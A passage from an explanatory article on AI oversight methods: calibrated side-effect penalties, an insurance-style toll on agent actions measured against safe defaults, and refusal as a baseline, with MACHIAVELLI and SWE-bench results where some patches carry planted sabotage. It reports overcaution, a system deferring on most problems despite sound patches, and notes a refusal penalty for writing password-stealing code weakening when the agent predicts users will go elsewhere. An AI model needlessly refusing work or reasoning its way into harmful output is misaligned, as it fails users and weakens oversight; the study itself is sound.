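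In another test, the system played text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, where players can lie, steal and kill. These games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was whichever option involved the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. In one game, a target of 15% cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with about the same reward. In the other, it cut them from 30% to 12%, but the reward fell from 435 to about 343. By this definition of loss, the baseline counts as harmless even when every option involves killing someone.

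### What calibration can correct

Learning something can change an overseer's scores for both the action and the baseline. The feedback on λ can correct for this if somebody records the harm. Suppose the robot from the wall example works through a long series of walls, each with a 90% chance that a crew is coming. Its penalty for demolition is only 0.1λ, so it knocks walls down while λ is below 5. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.3, each demolition raises λ by 0.27 if the designers count it as a loss of 1.

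Starting from λ = 1, the robot would destroy 15 walls before it started going around them. After that it would destroy about one in ten, the rate the designers said they would tolerate. With an ordinary updated baseline and λ fixed at 1, it would destroy them all. The method is much less useful against a harm that must never happen even once, and Overman and Bayati say it suits extremely rare catastrophes less well.

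Calibration can also backfire if the baseline action is harmful. In the reservoir example, the gate opens when the agent sends no command. Suppose sending no command is the baseline action, and λ has already risen far enough for the agent to choose it. The field floods, which counts as a loss and raises λ again, so each flood strengthens the agent's preference for the action that caused it.

Something similar may have happened in a small test that compared the method with ordinary attainable utility preservation. An agent crossed a grid full of animals, which multiplied in summer, and the baseline action was to stay put. The agent with a fixed weight waited longer in summer than the calibrated agent, up to 24 steps at a time, but its total harm was higher (88 against 61). The researchers blame a weight that didn't suit the season. But they measured harm by the number of animals in the square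 where the agent ended its move, and animals could appear there while it waited, so doing nothing could also count as harmful.

### A default in a contract

Insurers have a practical reason to fix the default in advance. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an AI agent a toll for each action with outside consequences:

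toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default)

where ρ is a measure of risk, which in the simplest case is the average loss. The contract lists a safe default for each kind of action. It should serve the same purpose as the action while committing the user to as little as possible.

| What the agent wants to do | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Send an email | Save a draft |
| Pay an invoice | Draft the payment for approval |
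| Execute a trade | Make the trade on paper only |
| Delete a database table | Log the proposed deletion |

The company operating the agent can't change the default after seeing the toll, since it would otherwise pick whichever default made the toll smallest. The agent has a budget for tolls. If an action's toll might exceed the remaining budget, the system blocks the action, takes the safe default or asks a person. Chen proves that the total toll will then stay within the budget, at a chosen confidence level, if the estimated upper limits on the tolls are valid.

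The contract doesn't fix the losses in the formula. Chen suggests estimating them with a simulator, a causal world model or records of past behaviour, all of which can improve. Suppose the agent wants to pay a $1,000 invoice that has a 20% chance of being fraudulent, so the average loss from paying is $200. The insurer first assumes that a manager checks every draft and catches any fraud. The expected loss from the default is then zero, so the toll is $200.

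The insurer later finds out that the manager approves 90% of drafts without reading them. Its estimate of the average loss from drafting the payment rises to $180, so the toll for paying directly falls to $20. The contract hasn't changed and paying the invoice is as risky as before, but a $500 budget that used to cover two such payments now covers 25, with an average total loss of $5,000. The guarantee still holds, because drafting those payments would have lost $4,500 on average.

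Chen also defines a premium for irreversible actions, based on the worst case across a set of plausible models. This premium is harder to change, because it stays at $200 until the insurer removes every model in which the manager reads every draft. The insurer could also respond to the discovery by changing the default, for example to a draft that a second manager has to approve. Somebody would first have to notice that the old default no longer worked, just as somebody has to notice that silence opens the reservoir gate.

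The comparison with inaction also determines which actions incur a toll. Under Chen's definition, an action has side effects only if it affects something external, such as a ledger or database, differently from doing nothing. An agent that deleted a file just as an automatic clean-up was about to delete it might therefore owe no toll.

### Refusing and stopping

For a language model agent, refusing or deferring looks like the natural no-op. An earlier version of the SWE-bench experiment shows how often a system can end up deferring. For each problem, it offered four options with fixed usefulness values: a thorough patch worth 10, two simpler patches worth 8 and 7, and deferral worth 3. The thorough patch was sabotaged 30% of the time, and the simpler ones never were.

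| Target | Accepted patches with a planted flaw | Deferred |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3% | 66.5% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 46.7% |
| 15% | 15.7% | 34.3% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 21.1% |

At the strictest target, the system deferred on two thirds of the problems, although fewer than a third included a sabotaged patch and it always had two sound patches to choose from. This is partly because deferral was the baseline, and the penalty counts every difference from the baseline's scores, including improvements. If each of the five overseers scores a sound patch one point higher than deferral, the patch's penalty is 5λ. The patch is worth at most 5 points more than deferral, so the system defers whenever λ is above 1.

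Counting only lower scores would remove this penalty on good work, but it would also remove a protection that Krakovna and colleagues found useful in the off-switch tests. Chen warns of a related problem with tolls. If an agent has no safer way to do the job, a toll on risk makes it refuse the job instead of switching to another method.

The method treats deferral as harmless, so it doesn't count the harm from leaving a problem unsolved as a loss. That harm is serious for some tasks. For example, if a patch would have closed a security hole, deferring leaves the hole open.

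Stopping partway through a job is different from refusing it at the start. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each original after copying it. If it refuses the job, all the records stay in the old database. If it stops after 600, neither database is complete, and software that uses either one may fail. The default for this job might be to finish the current record and keep both databases available, or to restore the originals. Choosing between these defaults requires knowing which programs depend on which database, and the agent may learn this only after it has begun.

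The outcome of a refusal also depends on what the user does next. Suppose somebody asks an agent for a program that steals passwords, and the agent expects them to give up if it refuses. With refusal as the baseline, the penalty for writing the program is β. If the agent learns that 90% of such users get the same program from another model after a refusal, the penalty falls to 0.1β. A flat rule against writing such programs wouldn't weaken this way, because the agent can apply it without predicting what the user will do.
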